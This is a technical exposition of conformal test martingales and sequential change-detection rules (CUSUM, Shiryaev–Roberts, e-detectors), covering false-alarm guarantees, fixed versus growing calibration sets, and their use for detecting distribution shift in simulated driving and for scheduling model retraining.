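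No monitor has both a false-alarm probability below one and a finite average run length. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm is 1 percent, then 99 percent of nominal runs never produce an alarm. Their waiting time is infinite, so the average over all runs is infinite too. A monitor with a finite average run length will therefore raise a false alarm eventually, with probability one.

What each measure means in practice depends on the frame rate and the number of vehicles. At 20 frames a second, an average run length of one million frames is 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that drive continuously and reset their monitors after each alarm would then raise about one false alarm every 50 seconds. If each vehicle has a probability of at most 0.01 of ever raising a false alarm, the expected number of vehicles that ever do so is at most ten, however long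 they drive. This holds even if the vehicles' alarms depend on one another, because expectations add.

The limit of ten applies to one uninterrupted run of each monitor. If an engineer resets the capital to one at the start of every drive, the 1 percent limit applies to each drive. At two drives per vehicle a day, the fleet could then average up to twenty false alarms a day.

### A new gambler at every frame

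The CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts rules avoid the shrinking-capital problem by letting a new gambler join before every frame. Each newcomer brings one unit of capital and copies the original gambler's bets from then on. If she joins after frame $i$, she holds $S_n/S_i$ after frame $n$, where $S$ is the conformal test martingale. Whenever the change comes, one gambler has just joined and has no earlier losses to recover.

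The conformal CUSUM statistic is the wealth of the richest gambler, and the conformal Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the wealth of all of them together:

$$C_n = \max_{0 \le i < n} \frac{S_n}{S_i}, \qquad R_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{S_n}{S_i}$$

Each rule raises an alarm when its statistic reaches a threshold $\gamma$. The betting functions must be strictly positive so that no ratio has a zero denominator.

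The monitor doesn't need to store the past capital. Starting from $C_0 = R_0 = 0$, it updates each statistic with the current betting factor:

$$C_n = f_n(p_n)\,\max(C_{n-1}, 1), \qquad R_n = f_n(p_n)\,(R_{n-1} + 1)$$

With the power bet $f(p) = 0.5\,p^{-0.5}$, two ordinary frames followed by two strange ones give these values:

| Frame | p-value | Factor | Capital | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
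| 1 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5 | 1.95 | 5.00 | 10.08 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 9.77 | 25.00 | 55.39 |

The original gambler ends with 9.77 because she paid for the two ordinary frames. The richest one joined after frame 2 and holds 25.

The recursions also prevent a numerical failure. When Vovk and colleagues computed the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic directly from the ratios, it went wrong shortly before the 200,000th observation because the capital had fallen below the smallest positive number the computer could store. That many observations would take less than three hours of driving.

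The classical versions of both rules use the likelihood ratio of known distributions before and after the change, and each is optimal under certain criteria. Vovk claims no optimality for the conformal versions, because they must handle an unknown distribution before the change and any departure from exchangeability after it.

### Why the average run length is at least the threshold

The proof for the Shiryaev–Roberts rule compares the gamblers' total wealth with the money they brought in. On nominal data every bet is fair, so the expected total after frame $n$, given the past p-values, is the previous total plus the newcomer's unit:

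$$\mathbb{E}[R_n \mid p_1, \ldots, p_{n-1}] = R_{n-1} + 1$$

Hence $R_n - n$ is a martingale that starts at zero. Choose a large number $L$ and stop at the alarm or at frame $L$, whichever comes first. A martingale stopped by a fixed deadline keeps its starting value on average, and at an alarm the total is at least $\gamma$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(T, L)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\min(T,L)}\big] \ge \gamma\,\mathbb{P}(T \le L)$$

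If an alarm is certain to come eventually, the right side tends to $\gamma$ as $L \to \infty$, so $\mathbb{E}[T] \ge \gamma$. Otherwise, $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is infinite and the bound still holds.

The result also holds for CUSUM because the largest of several positive numbers is never greater than their sum, so $R_n$ reaches $\gamma$ no later than $C_n$ does. With the same threshold, CUSUM therefore never raises an alarm before Shiryaev–Roberts, and its average run length is also at least $\gamma$.

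The bound is nearly exact for Shiryaev–Roberts. Vovk and colleagues simulated the rule 100,000 times with a threshold of one million, and the mean time to an alarm was 1.125 million observations. The mean exceeds one million because the last bet usually carries the statistic past the threshold. The median was 0.781 million, and a quarter of the runs ended within 0.32 million, which is about four and a half hours of driving. These figures closely match an exponential distribution, in which an alarm is equally likely at every moment however long the monitor has been running.

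The bound can be very loose for CUSUM. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, give the extreme case of gamblers who never bet. Their total wealth after $n$ frames is $n$, so the Shiryaev–Roberts rule raises its alarm at exactly frame $\gamma$. The richest gambler always holds one unit, so CUSUM never raises an alarm if its threshold is above one.

### From repeated tests to e-detectors

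Gary Lorden had already found a general way to build such rules in 1971. As described in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023), his method starts a new copy of a sequential test at every observation and raises an alarm as soon as any copy rejects. If the test has probability at most $\alpha$ of ever rejecting on nominal data, the average run length is at least $1/\alpha$. Conformal CUSUM fits this scheme if each copy is a gambler who rejects when her capital reaches $\gamma = 1/\alpha$.

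Shekhar and Ramdas replace the tests with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of sets, one per observation, that with probability at least $1-\alpha$ all contain an unknown quantity, such as a mean. Their monitor starts a new sequence at every observation and raises an alarm when the current sets no longer have a point in common. It also has an average run length of at least $1/\alpha$. Unlike in Lorden's setting, the distribution before the change does not need to be known.

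In Lorden's scheme, the copies do not share evidence. Shin and colleagues allow them to pool it. Their building block is the e-process, a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most one at any stopping time when nothing has changed. A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only the information available so far. The conformal test martingale is an e-process. An e-detector is a nonnegative process $M$ that satisfies

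$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

at every stopping time $\tau$ when nothing has changed. The total wealth of the gamblers has this property because only one unit comes in per frame, and so does the wealth of the richest. The bound on the run length follows in one line. If the alarm comes when $M$ first reaches $\gamma$, then $\mathbb{E}[T] \ge \mathbb{E}[M_T] \ge \gamma$.

The general form gives a designer more freedom. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so one monitor can average the Shiryaev–Roberts statistics for several exponents of the power bet and compare the result with a single threshold. A designer can also use e-processes for problems where no useful martingale exists. For example, no nontrivial nonnegative supermartingale can test whether data come from a log-concave density, a broad class that includes the normal distributions, but Shin and colleagues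 cite a powerful e-process that can.

For conformal monitors, the inequality covers only stopping times based on the p-values, because the capital is a martingale only with respect to their history. The bound on the average run length still holds, since the alarm depends only on the p-values.

Shin and colleagues also use this construction to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Suppose the gambler who joins before frame $j$ brings $w_j$ units, and these amounts sum to at most one. The total wealth is then an e-process, so a false alarm at threshold $1/\alpha$ has probability at most $\alpha$. One choice is $w_j = 6/(\pi^2 j^2)$. The gambler who joins after an hour of driving then brings about $10^{-10}$ units, far more than the $10^{-124}$ that the original gambler has left. The detection delay still grows with the time of the change, typically like its logarithm.

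### False alarms that come early

A monitor with an average run length of one million frames can still raise many early false alarms. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that tosses a coin at the first observation, raises an alarm immediately if it shows heads, and otherwise raises one at observation 7. Its average run length is 4, but half of its runs end in an alarm at observation 1. If the later alarm comes at observation 1,999,999 instead, the average is one million frames, and half the vehicles still raise a false alarm on their first frame.

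E-detectors exclude such rules. In the inequality from the Shiryaev–Roberts proof, $\min(T, L)$ is at most $L$. Writing $m$ for $L$ gives

$$\mathbb{P}(T \le m) \le \frac{m}{\gamma}$$

for every number of frames $m$. The same argument works for any e-detector. With $\gamma$ at one million, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.002 percent in the first second and 7.2 percent in the first hour. The bound also gives a threshold for an episode of known length. For a braking maneuver of 140 frames, $\gamma = 14{,}000$ keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1 percent. Over so short a stretch the capital has lost little, so the plain capital rule with threshold 100 gives the same guarantee and will usually react sooner.

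Ramdas proves a version in which the length of the episode is itself random:

$$\mathbb{P}(T \le \sigma) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{\gamma}$$

for every stopping time $\sigma$. If drives last 20 minutes on average, the chance of a false alarm during a drive is at most 2.4 percent when $\gamma$ is one million, even if some drives are much longer than others. For a conformal monitor, the end of the drive may depend on the past p-values or on something unrelated to the images, such as a timetable. The bound does not cover drives that end because of what the camera sees.

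Ramdas also shows that a rule satisfies this inequality for every stopping time if and only if it amounts to waiting until some e-detector reaches $\gamma$. Rules that control only the average run length need a broader class, the weak e-detectors, which must satisfy $\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$ only at the times when $M$ first crosses a level. Every rule with an average run length of at least $\gamma$ can be obtained by thresholding a weak e-detector at $\gamma$. The proof uses a process that is zero before the alarm and $\gamma$ from the alarm onward. Its value at the alarm time $T$ is $\gamma$, which is at most $\mathbb{E}[T]$ by assumption.

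This result does not help with designing a monitor, because the process in the proof only restates the rule. Ramdas therefore regards weak e-detectors as a tool for formal completeness. The average of two weak e-detectors also need not be a weak e-detector. Suppose a second coin-toss monitor raises its early alarm on tails instead of heads. The average of the two processes then reaches level 2 at observation 1 in every run, but the inequality allows an expected value of only 1 there.

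Early false alarms may be worth accepting if a change is most likely at the start, as when a car leaves the garage in heavy rain. Ramdas compares rules for detecting a one-standard-deviation rise in the mean of normal observations, with an average run length of 100. A rule that accepts a 10 percent chance of a false alarm on the first observation has a 39 percent chance of detecting an immediate change on that observation, whereas no rule that satisfies the $m/\gamma$ bound can exceed 9.2 percent. The first rule is slower when the change comes later, with a worst-case average delay of about 11.5 observations, compared with 10.8 for a rule with the same false-alarm chance at every observation.

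The $m/\gamma$ bound cannot replace control of the average run length either. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, notes that the bound guarantees an average run length of only $\gamma/2$. For example, an alarm raised at a frame drawn uniformly from 1 to $\gamma$ satisfies the bound, but its average run length is $(\gamma+1)/2$. E-detectors satisfy the bound and also control the average run length.

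### Resetting after an alarm

In Vovk's version of the rules, a monitor that stays in service after an alarm restarts its statistic at zero while the martingale continues. The expected time to the next false alarm is again at least $\gamma$. Vovk also proves that, on nominal data, the number of alarms divided by the number of observations is at most $1/\gamma$ in the long run, with probability one.

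The bound on the expected gaps does not by itself imply this. Vovk constructs alarm times whose gaps all have expected length exactly $\gamma$, but whose $k$th gap is a single observation with probability $1 - 1/k^2$ and very long otherwise. From some point on, there is an alarm at every observation. His proof for the Shiryaev–Roberts rule therefore also has to use how the statistic grows.

Resetting also hardly affects the probability guarantee if the monitor resets only after an alarm. After a first false alarm, with the capital back at one and the threshold at 100, the chance of a second is at most 1 percent. The expected number of false alarms per vehicle is therefore at most $0.01 + 0.01^2 + \cdots$, or about 0.0101.

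If the alarm was genuine, resetting the statistic is not enough, because the p-values still compare new frames with old nominal ones and the system may still perform badly. The engineer has to decide whether to retrain it.

### Deciding when to retrain

Vovk and colleagues turn these rules into two schedules for retraining a prediction model. Both schedules start from a target lifespan, such as one million observations, and split the training data into three folds. They train a model on each pair of folds and use the remaining fold for calibration, which gives three martingales. A fourth model, trained on all the data, serves users, and the other three are used only to monitor it.

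Under the variable schedule, the engineer retrains when two of the three martingales reach 100 or when two of the three Shiryaev–Roberts statistics reach the target lifespan. The martingales cover the early period, before their capital has shrunk much, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistics cover the rest. Without a change, the model's average lifespan is about the target. The theorem guarantees this for each statistic, but the rule waits for the second of three alarms. If the three waiting times were independent and exponential, the second alarm would come, on average, at five sixths of the average time for one statistic, or about 940,000 observations in the simulated case. Individual lifespans vary widely, which Vovk and colleagues consider a problem when retraining has to be planned.

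Under the fixed schedule, the engineer retrains on a planned date, and retrains earlier only if there is strong evidence of a change. The engineer therefore needs a limit on the probability of a false alarm before that date. The theorem that CUSUM's average run length is at least its threshold is too loose to provide one, so Vovk and colleagues estimated the probability by simulation. They could do this because conformal p-values are independent and uniform on any exchangeable data. With a threshold of 400,000, CUSUM raised a false alarm within a million observations in 820 of 100,000 runs, and the confidence interval for the true probability lies entirely below 1 percent.

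The overall limit on the false alarm probability for the fixed schedule is 3 percent. If each of three martingales reaches 100 with probability at most 1 percent, the expected number that do so is at most 0.03. The probability that at least two do so is therefore at most 1.5 percent, however much the folds depend on one another. The CUSUM statistics add another 1.5 percent to the limit.

Both schedules leave a gap between their early and late rules, because after about a thousand observations the capital is too small to recover quickly and a CUSUM threshold of 400,000 is still very high. Vovk and colleagues suggest a rising threshold, $4n$ at observation $n$. In their simulations, this raised a false alarm within a million observations in 793 of 100,000 runs. By their calculation, the capital rule is best for the first 907 observations, the rising threshold from then until observation 100,000,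 and the constant threshold after that. For the braking car, the switches would come after 45 seconds and 83 minutes.

They tested the alarm rules on the wine data described earlier, which contain 4,898 white wines and 1,599 red ones. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they trained a model on 1,000 white wines, calibrated on another 1,000, and then switched to red wines. The table gives the median number of red wines observed before each rule raised an alarm.

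| Model and score | Capital reaches 100 | CUSUM reaches 10,000 | Shiryaev–Roberts reaches 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, signed error | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Random forest, signed error | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Support vector regression, signed error | 156 | 156 | 142 |
| Random forest, absolute error | 222 | 221 | 203 |
| Support vector regression, absolute error | 720 | 721 | 562 |
| Distance to nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |

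The choice of score and model mattered far more than the choice of rule. With support vector regression and the absolute error, at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm under any of the three rules. The neural network most urgently needed retraining, because its predictions suffered most from the switch to red wine, and its signed errors produced the fastest alarms of any model.

The three rules performed similarly partly because the change came early. After 1,000 calibration wines, the Simple Jumper's capital is typically about 0.02, so it has to grow about 5,000-fold to reach 100, which is close to the growth CUSUM requires. The rules would have differed sharply if the change had come after a million observations, but the experiment did not include such a late change.

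Vovk and colleagues do not settle which data to use for retraining. They suggest running a martingale backwards from the most recent observations until it detects a change, then training the new model on the data the martingale has processed.

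## Which past scores to compare with: growing and fixed reference sets

The independence of conformal p-values depends on adding each new score to the reference set after testing it. After a change, this growing set also takes in the unusual scores, which makes later unusual scores look ordinary, an effect called contamination. A fixed calibration set avoids this, but its p-values are not independent, so multiplying bets on them no longer gives a martingale. Two corrections for the fixed set appeared in 2026, and they give different guarantees about false alarms.

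### How a growing set loses the signal

Suppose a growing reference set starts with 100 nominal scores, and every later score is larger than all of them. The first of these shifted scores is the largest of 101, so its p-value lies between 0 and 1/101. The $k$th also exceeds all 100 nominal scores, but its rank among the $k$ shifted ones is random, so its p-value is uniform between 0 and $k/(100+k)$.

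The table shows how this affects the power bet $f(p) = 0.5\,p^{-0.5}$. The last column gives the factor by which the capital changes in a typical run.

| Shifted frame | Largest possible p-value | Average p-value | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.17 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

The capital shrinks from the 213th shifted frame onward, although every frame is still stranger than anything in the nominal data. This decline does no harm when the change is this large, because the capital typically passes 100 at the third shifted frame.

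Contamination matters for milder changes. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the change raises their mean by a quarter of a standard deviation. Against the nominal distribution, the average p-value falls from 0.5 to 0.43. A gambler who knew that distribution and chose the best linear bet would typically reach a capital of 100 after about 156 frames. With a growing set that starts with 100 nominal scores, the 0.07 drop is multiplied by $100/(100+k)$ once $k$ post-change scores have joined the set. Her total gain over an unlimited run is then finite, and even with the best slope at every frame, her capital typically levels off near 19.

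Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) show the effect in simulation in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. They started with 100 reference scores, streamed 300 nominal ones, and then raised the mean by one standard deviation for 2,000 observations. The growing-set p-values fell sharply at the change and then drifted back toward one half. By the arithmetic above, their average is near 0.24 just after the change and near 0.46 at the end. The p-values from a fixed set stayed at their new level after the change.

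The CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts rules do not solve this problem. They give each new gambler fresh capital, but a gambler who joins long after the change bets on p-values that are already close to uniform.

Contamination is mainly a risk early in deployment. After an hour of nominal driving at 20 frames a second, the reference set holds 72,000 nominal scores, and heavy rain would have to last an hour to halve the signal.

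### Why a fixed set breaks the proof

Nine calibration scores divide the range of possible scores into ten cells, with one below the lowest score, one above the highest, and eight in between. On a nominal drive, the next score falls in the top cell with probability 0.1 when averaged over calibration sets, but the probability for any one set may be much higher or lower.

All later frames share that probability, which makes them dependent. If one frame lands in the top cell, the nine scores were probably lower than usual, so the next frame is more likely to land there too. Two given frames both land in the top cell with probability $2/110$, or about 0.018, compared with 0.01 if they were independent. A gambler who learns from past p-values can profit from this pattern even when nothing has changed.

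Her profit is slow but steady. With 1,000 calibration scores, the average nominal p-value typically differs from one half by about 0.009. The best linear bet turns this bias into a gain of about 0.05 percent a frame, which takes the capital from 1 to 100 in roughly 9,200 independent frames, or under eight minutes of video. Shaer and colleagues simulated a monitor that bets on fixed-set p-values as if they were independent. Its false-alarm rate exceeded the 5 percent limit even with large reference sets, and by more with small ones. Some monitors built for simulated driving reuse a calibration set in this way without a correction.

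### The exact rule for the next rank

Kuang and Xia worked out how the ranks depend on one another. Let $n$ be the number of calibration scores, and let $N_j$ be the number of the first $t-1$ frames that fell in cell $j$. If nothing has changed, frame $t$ falls in cell $j$ with probability

$$\pi_{t,j} = \frac{1 + N_j}{n + t}$$

given all the earlier ranks. Suppose there are nine calibration scores and four of the first ten frames fell in the top cell. The chance that the eleventh does so is $(1+4)/(9+11) = 0.25$. A monitor that ignores the dependence assumes 0.1.

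The rule follows from counting gaps. The nine calibration scores and the scores of the ten past frames, placed in order, make 19 scores with 20 gaps, including the two ends. If all the scores are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to fall in any gap, whatever the order of the earlier ones. The four past frames in the top cell split it into five gaps, so its probability is 5/20. This argument requires only exchangeability, whereas Kuang and Xia prove the rule for independent draws in a different way. They note that it is the law of a Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour.

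The rule makes a fair game possible again. Before each frame, the gambler spreads her money over the cells in any proportions $q_{t,1}, \ldots, q_{t,n+1}$ that add up to one. If the frame lands in cell $j$, her capital changes by the factor $q_{t,j}/\pi_{t,j}$. The average factor is one, since

$$\sum_{j} \pi_{t,j}\, \frac{q_{t,j}}{\pi_{t,j}} = \sum_j q_{t,j} = 1$$

Her capital is therefore a martingale, which Kuang and Xia call a predictive rank martingale, and Ville's inequality applies for every calibration size. In the example, a gambler who puts half her money on the top cell doubles her capital if the eleventh frame lands there. The monitor that assumes a probability of 0.1 would have multiplied her capital by 5.

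The linear bets described earlier fit this scheme. Kuang and Xia take the frame's position among the calibration scores, subtract the average position that the exact rule predicts, and multiply the difference by a learned slope between $-1$ and 1. They do the same for the dispersion bet.

The signal still fades when the calibration set is fixed. After a change, the shifted frames pile up in a few cells, and the exact rule then assigns those cells higher probability. Kuang and Xia's formula for the average payoff contains the factor $(n+1)/(n+t)$, so with 100 calibration scores, a change at the first frame loses half its signal after about 100 frames. In the example where every new score exceeds 100 nominal ones, the rule gives the top cell probability $k/(100+k)$ at the $k$th frame. A gambler who bets everything on that cell multiplies her capital by $(100+k)/k$, the same as the best bet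 on growing-set p-values would earn.

The match occurs because the past growing-set p-values show where each frame fell relative to the calibration scores, so a growing-set gambler could place every bet that the exact rule allows. The exact rule's practical advantage is that its bets need not rank shifted scores against one another. At the 200th shifted frame of the example, the growing-set p-value can be anywhere up to 0.67, so a linear bet on it sometimes loses, whereas the corresponding bet on the cell always wins, though its gain shrinks over time.

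### Taxing each bet

Shaer and colleagues take another route. Instead of modelling the dependence, they charge the gambler for the possible error in the calibration set. For a calibration set of $n$ independent scores, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the fraction of calibration scores below any level can be from the true nominal probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

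$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

at every level simultaneously. For $\delta = 0.1$, this band has a half-width of 0.27 with 20 scores, 0.12 with 100, and 0.039 with 1,000.

The gambler then bets on fixed-set p-values with the factor

$$1 + \eta\,(p - 0.5) - |\eta|\,\epsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the slope she chose before the frame. The last term is the tax, which she pays whether she wins or loses. If the calibration set is within the band, the average nominal p-value is at most $\epsilon$ away from one half, so the tax cancels any profit she could make from the bias. Her capital then cannot grow on average while the system stays nominal. The published version also rescales the bet and smooths the tax near $\eta = 0$ so that an algorithm can learn the slope. The result is a conditional conformal test martingale.

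The payoff of a taxed bet does not fade as it does under the exact rule, because the expected p-value stays the same for as long as the change lasts. Shaer and colleagues prove that the monitor eventually raises an alarm with probability one if the average p-value after the change is more than $\epsilon$ away from one half. They also bound the expected delay for a change at the first observation. The bound grows roughly like $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the average p-value and one half, minus $\epsilon$.

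The correction for a finite calibration set makes small changes much harder to detect. If scores rise by a quarter of a standard deviation, the average p-value shifts by 0.07, so with $\delta = 0.1$ the monitor needs more than about 300 calibration scores before any linear bet gains on average. With 1,000 scores, the correction removes 0.039 of the 0.07 shift, and the capital takes about five times as long to reach a given threshold as it would without the correction.

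*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) keeps the taxed bet but sets its size differently, which shortens the detection delay when the change follows a long nominal period. The paper shows that a taxed bet amounts to dividing one's money among cash, a bet on high p-values and a bet on low ones, so an investment rule that needs no tuning can set the slope.

### Two kinds of guarantee

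The two methods control different false-alarm probabilities. Kuang and Xia bound the probability averaged over both the stream and the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. Shaer and colleagues bound the probability for a given calibration set, and their bound holds for a fraction of at least $1-\delta$ of the sets but may fail for the rest.

The taxed guarantee is attractive because an engineer normally deploys a vehicle with one calibration set, and an average over sets she did not draw is little comfort to her. Kuang and Xia object that people may read the level $\alpha$ as the overall false-alarm rate. If the monitor raised a false alarm for every set outside the band, the overall probability could be as high as

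$$\alpha(1-\delta) + \delta$$

Shaer and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$ in their simulations, so the bound is 14.5 percent. Lowering $\alpha$ can't bring it to 5 percent while $\delta$ stays at 0.1. Liu and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the first, state the same bound as $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\delta$. Liu and colleagues do not discuss the exact rule, which came out after the paper by Shaer and colleagues.

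Kuang and Xia also give a case in which the taxed monitor's false-alarm probability exceeds $\alpha$. With five calibration scores, $\delta = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, they prove that this probability is at least 0.0122. The average guarantee can therefore fail, but the excess is small, and nobody would choose a band that may be wrong for 90 percent of calibration sets.

Their other case matters more in practice. They fed the released code a stream of fair coin tosses, with 1,000 tosses for calibration and no change. It raised a false alarm within 200 observations in all 5,000 runs, while the monitor based on the exact rule did so in 3.4 percent of runs. The code counts tied scores without breaking ties at random, so one side of the coin always gets a value of 1 and the other about 0.5, for an average of 0.75. The theorem assumes an average of one half, which holds when scores have a continuous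 distribution, a condition Liu and colleagues state. Random tie-breaking would restore that average. An engineer whose score is a count, such as the number of objects detected in a frame, should check for this problem before using the taxed monitor.

Kuang and Xia ran both methods on continuous scores from normally distributed nominal data, with calibration sets of 10 to 5,000 scores and 10,000 runs of 20,000 observations each. Neither method's false alarm rate exceeded the 5 percent level at any calibration size, and the taxed monitor's rate was further below it.

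A monitor with either guarantee can also provide the other if it is made somewhat more conservative. An engineer who wants the false-alarm probability to be at most 5 percent for at least 90 percent of calibration sets can run the exact-rule monitor at an average level of 0.5 percent, which raises the threshold from 20 to 200. This works because the average would exceed 0.5 percent if more than a tenth of the sets had a probability above 5 percent. Conversely, a monitor that uses the confidence band keeps the overall probability at or below 5 percent with $\delta = 0.025$ and a threshold of 39. With 1,000 calibration scores, this widens the band from 0.039 to 0.047.

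Kuang and Xia prove that if a monitor's false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha$ for every calibration set and every nominal distribution, its probability of detecting any change is also at most $\alpha$. For any calibration set and any shifted distribution, mixing the shifted distribution with a tiny weight on the calibration scores gives a nominal distribution that could have produced the set. A stream of shifted scores is almost exactly nominal under this mixture, so the monitor can raise an alarm on it with probability at most about $\alpha$. A useful monitor therefore needs an exception like the one Shaer and colleagues make for a fraction $\delta$ of the sets.

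### How fast the monitors react

Kuang and Xia reran nine simulations from Shaer and colleagues. Each used 1,000 calibration scores from a standard normal distribution, a false-alarm level of 5 percent and 1,000 repetitions. The change was an immediate rise in the mean, a rise of two standard deviations after a nominal period, or a gradual drift. The table shows how many observations after the change began it took for 80 percent of the runs to raise an alarm.

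| Change in the mean | Exact rule, linear bet | Exact rule, linear and dispersion bets | Taxed bet | Growing set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, 1 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 37 |
| Immediate, 1.5 | 15 | 17 | 17 | 24 |
| Immediate, 2 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| Rise of 2 at observation 200 | 27 | 27 | 34 | 38 |
| Rise of 2 at observation 600 | 43 | 42 | 55 | 61 |
| Rise of 2 at observation 4,000 | 113 | 111 | 147 | 167 |
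| Drift of 0.015 per observation | 68 | 71 | 77 | 76 |
| Drift of 0.03 per observation | 44 | 46 | 49 | 52 |
| Drift of 0.05 per observation | 33 | 35 | 37 | 40 |

In every setting, the linear bet against the exact rule was 10 to 23 percent faster than the taxed bet and 10 to 42 percent faster than the growing-set martingale. All nine changes move the mean, which suits linear bets. The three linear monitors all fail on the symmetric changes described earlier.

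Contamination explains little of these differences. After an immediate change, 37 shifted scores make up less than 4 percent of a reference set that began with 1,000 nominal ones. The size of the bets differed much more. In the code that Kuang and Xia ran, the growing-set martingale was limited to slopes between -0.5 and 0.5, while the exact-rule monitor could go up to 1 and the taxed monitor, after rescaling, could reach about 0.93. Neither group tested a growing-set martingale with a slope limit of 1, so the table cannot separate the effect of the reference set from that of larger bets.

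Small calibration sets make a harder test. Kuang and Xia used CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur. Their score was the entropy of an image classifier's output, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many categories. They calibrated on 20, 30 or 50 clean images, then streamed up to 5,000 images at the worst level of corruption, with 150 trials for each calibration size. The numbers are again counts of observations until 80 percent detection.

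| Calibration images | Exact rule, linear bet | Exact rule, linear and dispersion bets | Growing set | Taxed bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 40 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 28 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 26 | 40 | 94 |

Contamination is severe here because 20 corrupted images make up half of a growing set that began with 20 clean ones. The signal under the exact rule fades at nearly the same rate, but the rule makes larger bets and so gains more before the signal fades. The growing-set martingale can gain at most 25 percent per image, so it grows much less before the p-values return toward one half. Starting it with 50 clean images narrows the gap from a factor of six to a factor of two.

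The taxed monitor fails for a different reason. This experiment used $\delta = 0.05$, so the band is 0.30 with 20 images, 0.25 with 30 and 0.19 with 50. With 20 images, a corruption must push the average p-value more than 0.30 away from one half before the monitor can gain.

Shaer and colleagues do not recommend their method for such small sets. They tested it on ImageNet-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to larger photographs, again using a classifier's entropy as the score. It detected the shift faster than the growing-set martingale with 500 or 4,000 reference images but not with 100, and they suggest about 500 as a reasonable minimum. The advantage was largest for blur and weather effects, which shift the score most, and smallest for digital corruptions. Kuang and Xia's image experiments stop at 50 calibration images, so the two corrections have not been compared on images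 at the set sizes where the taxed bet works well.

### What a small calibration set cannot detect

A monitor that must work for every nominal distribution faces a limit that waiting longer does not remove. Kuang and Xia derive it by comparing two situations. In one, the calibration scores come from the nominal distribution $P$ and the stream from a shifted distribution $Q$, so the monitor should raise an alarm. In the other, both come from $Q$, so any alarm is false.

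The stream has the same distribution in both situations, and only the calibration scores differ. An unlimited stream can reveal $Q$ completely, but it adds no information about $P$. The monitor's probability of detecting the change is therefore at most the power of the best test, at the same false-alarm level, that uses only the $n$ calibration scores to decide whether they came from $P$ or $Q$.

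For normal scores whose mean moves by $\mu$ standard deviations, the limit is

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{n}\,|\mu| - z_\alpha\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. With 20 calibration scores, a shift of half a standard deviation and a level of 0.05, this gives $\Phi(2.24 - 1.64)$, or about 0.72. More than a quarter of such changes will go undetected however long the monitor runs. At a level of 0.01, the limit falls to 0.46. To raise it to 99 percent at the 0.05 level, the engineer needs 64 calibration scores, and a real monitor will need more, because the limit assumes a test that knows both distributions.

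The limit also applies to growing reference sets, because its proof uses only the bound on false alarms. The linear gambler's capital stalled near 19 for the quarter-deviation shift after 100 nominal scores. No method with a false-alarm level of 1 percent can detect that shift more than about 57 percent of the time.

The taxed monitor must be judged at its overall false-alarm probability instead of at $\alpha$, so its limit is higher. With 20 scores the higher limit does not help, because a shift of half a standard deviation moves the average p-value by only 0.14, less than the band of 0.27.

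Nominal frames that arrive before the change raise the limit because they also provide information about $P$. If the change comes after $\nu$ nominal frames, the same argument holds with $n + \nu$ in place of $n$. More calibration data also raises the limit, and does so from the first frame. With 2,040 independent calibration scores, the number Cai and Koutsoukos collected for the braking car, the limit at the 0.05 level is already above 99 percent for a shift of only a tenth of a standard deviation.

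## Out-of-distribution detection in simulated driving

A large calibration set helps only if the score is sensitive to the change. Cai and Koutsoukos brought conformal test martingales to driving in 2020 by training neural networks to compute such a score from each camera image in real time. One of their two detectors scores an image by how badly a network reproduces it. The other uses the network described earlier, which maps nominal images close to a single point.

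### Two detectors with learned scores

The first detector uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that train together. The encoder compresses an image into a probability distribution over 1,024 hidden numbers, the latent variables. The decoder turns a random draw from that distribution back into an image. After training on the 8,160 nominal images, the pair reproduces similar images well and unfamiliar ones usually less well. For each new frame, the detector works as follows:

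1. It draws $N$ points from the encoder's distribution for the frame, and the decoder turns each point into a reconstruction.
2. The squared difference between the frame and the $k$th reconstruction is the $k$th score.
3. The fraction of calibration scores at least as large as the $k$th score is the p-value $p_k$.
4. The simple mixture of power bets combines the $N$ p-values into one martingale value $M_t$ for the frame.
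5. A CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these values from frame to frame:

$$A_t = \max(0,\; A_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - \delta)$$

The detector raises an alarm when $A_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The constant $\delta$ pulls the sum back towards zero on nominal frames.

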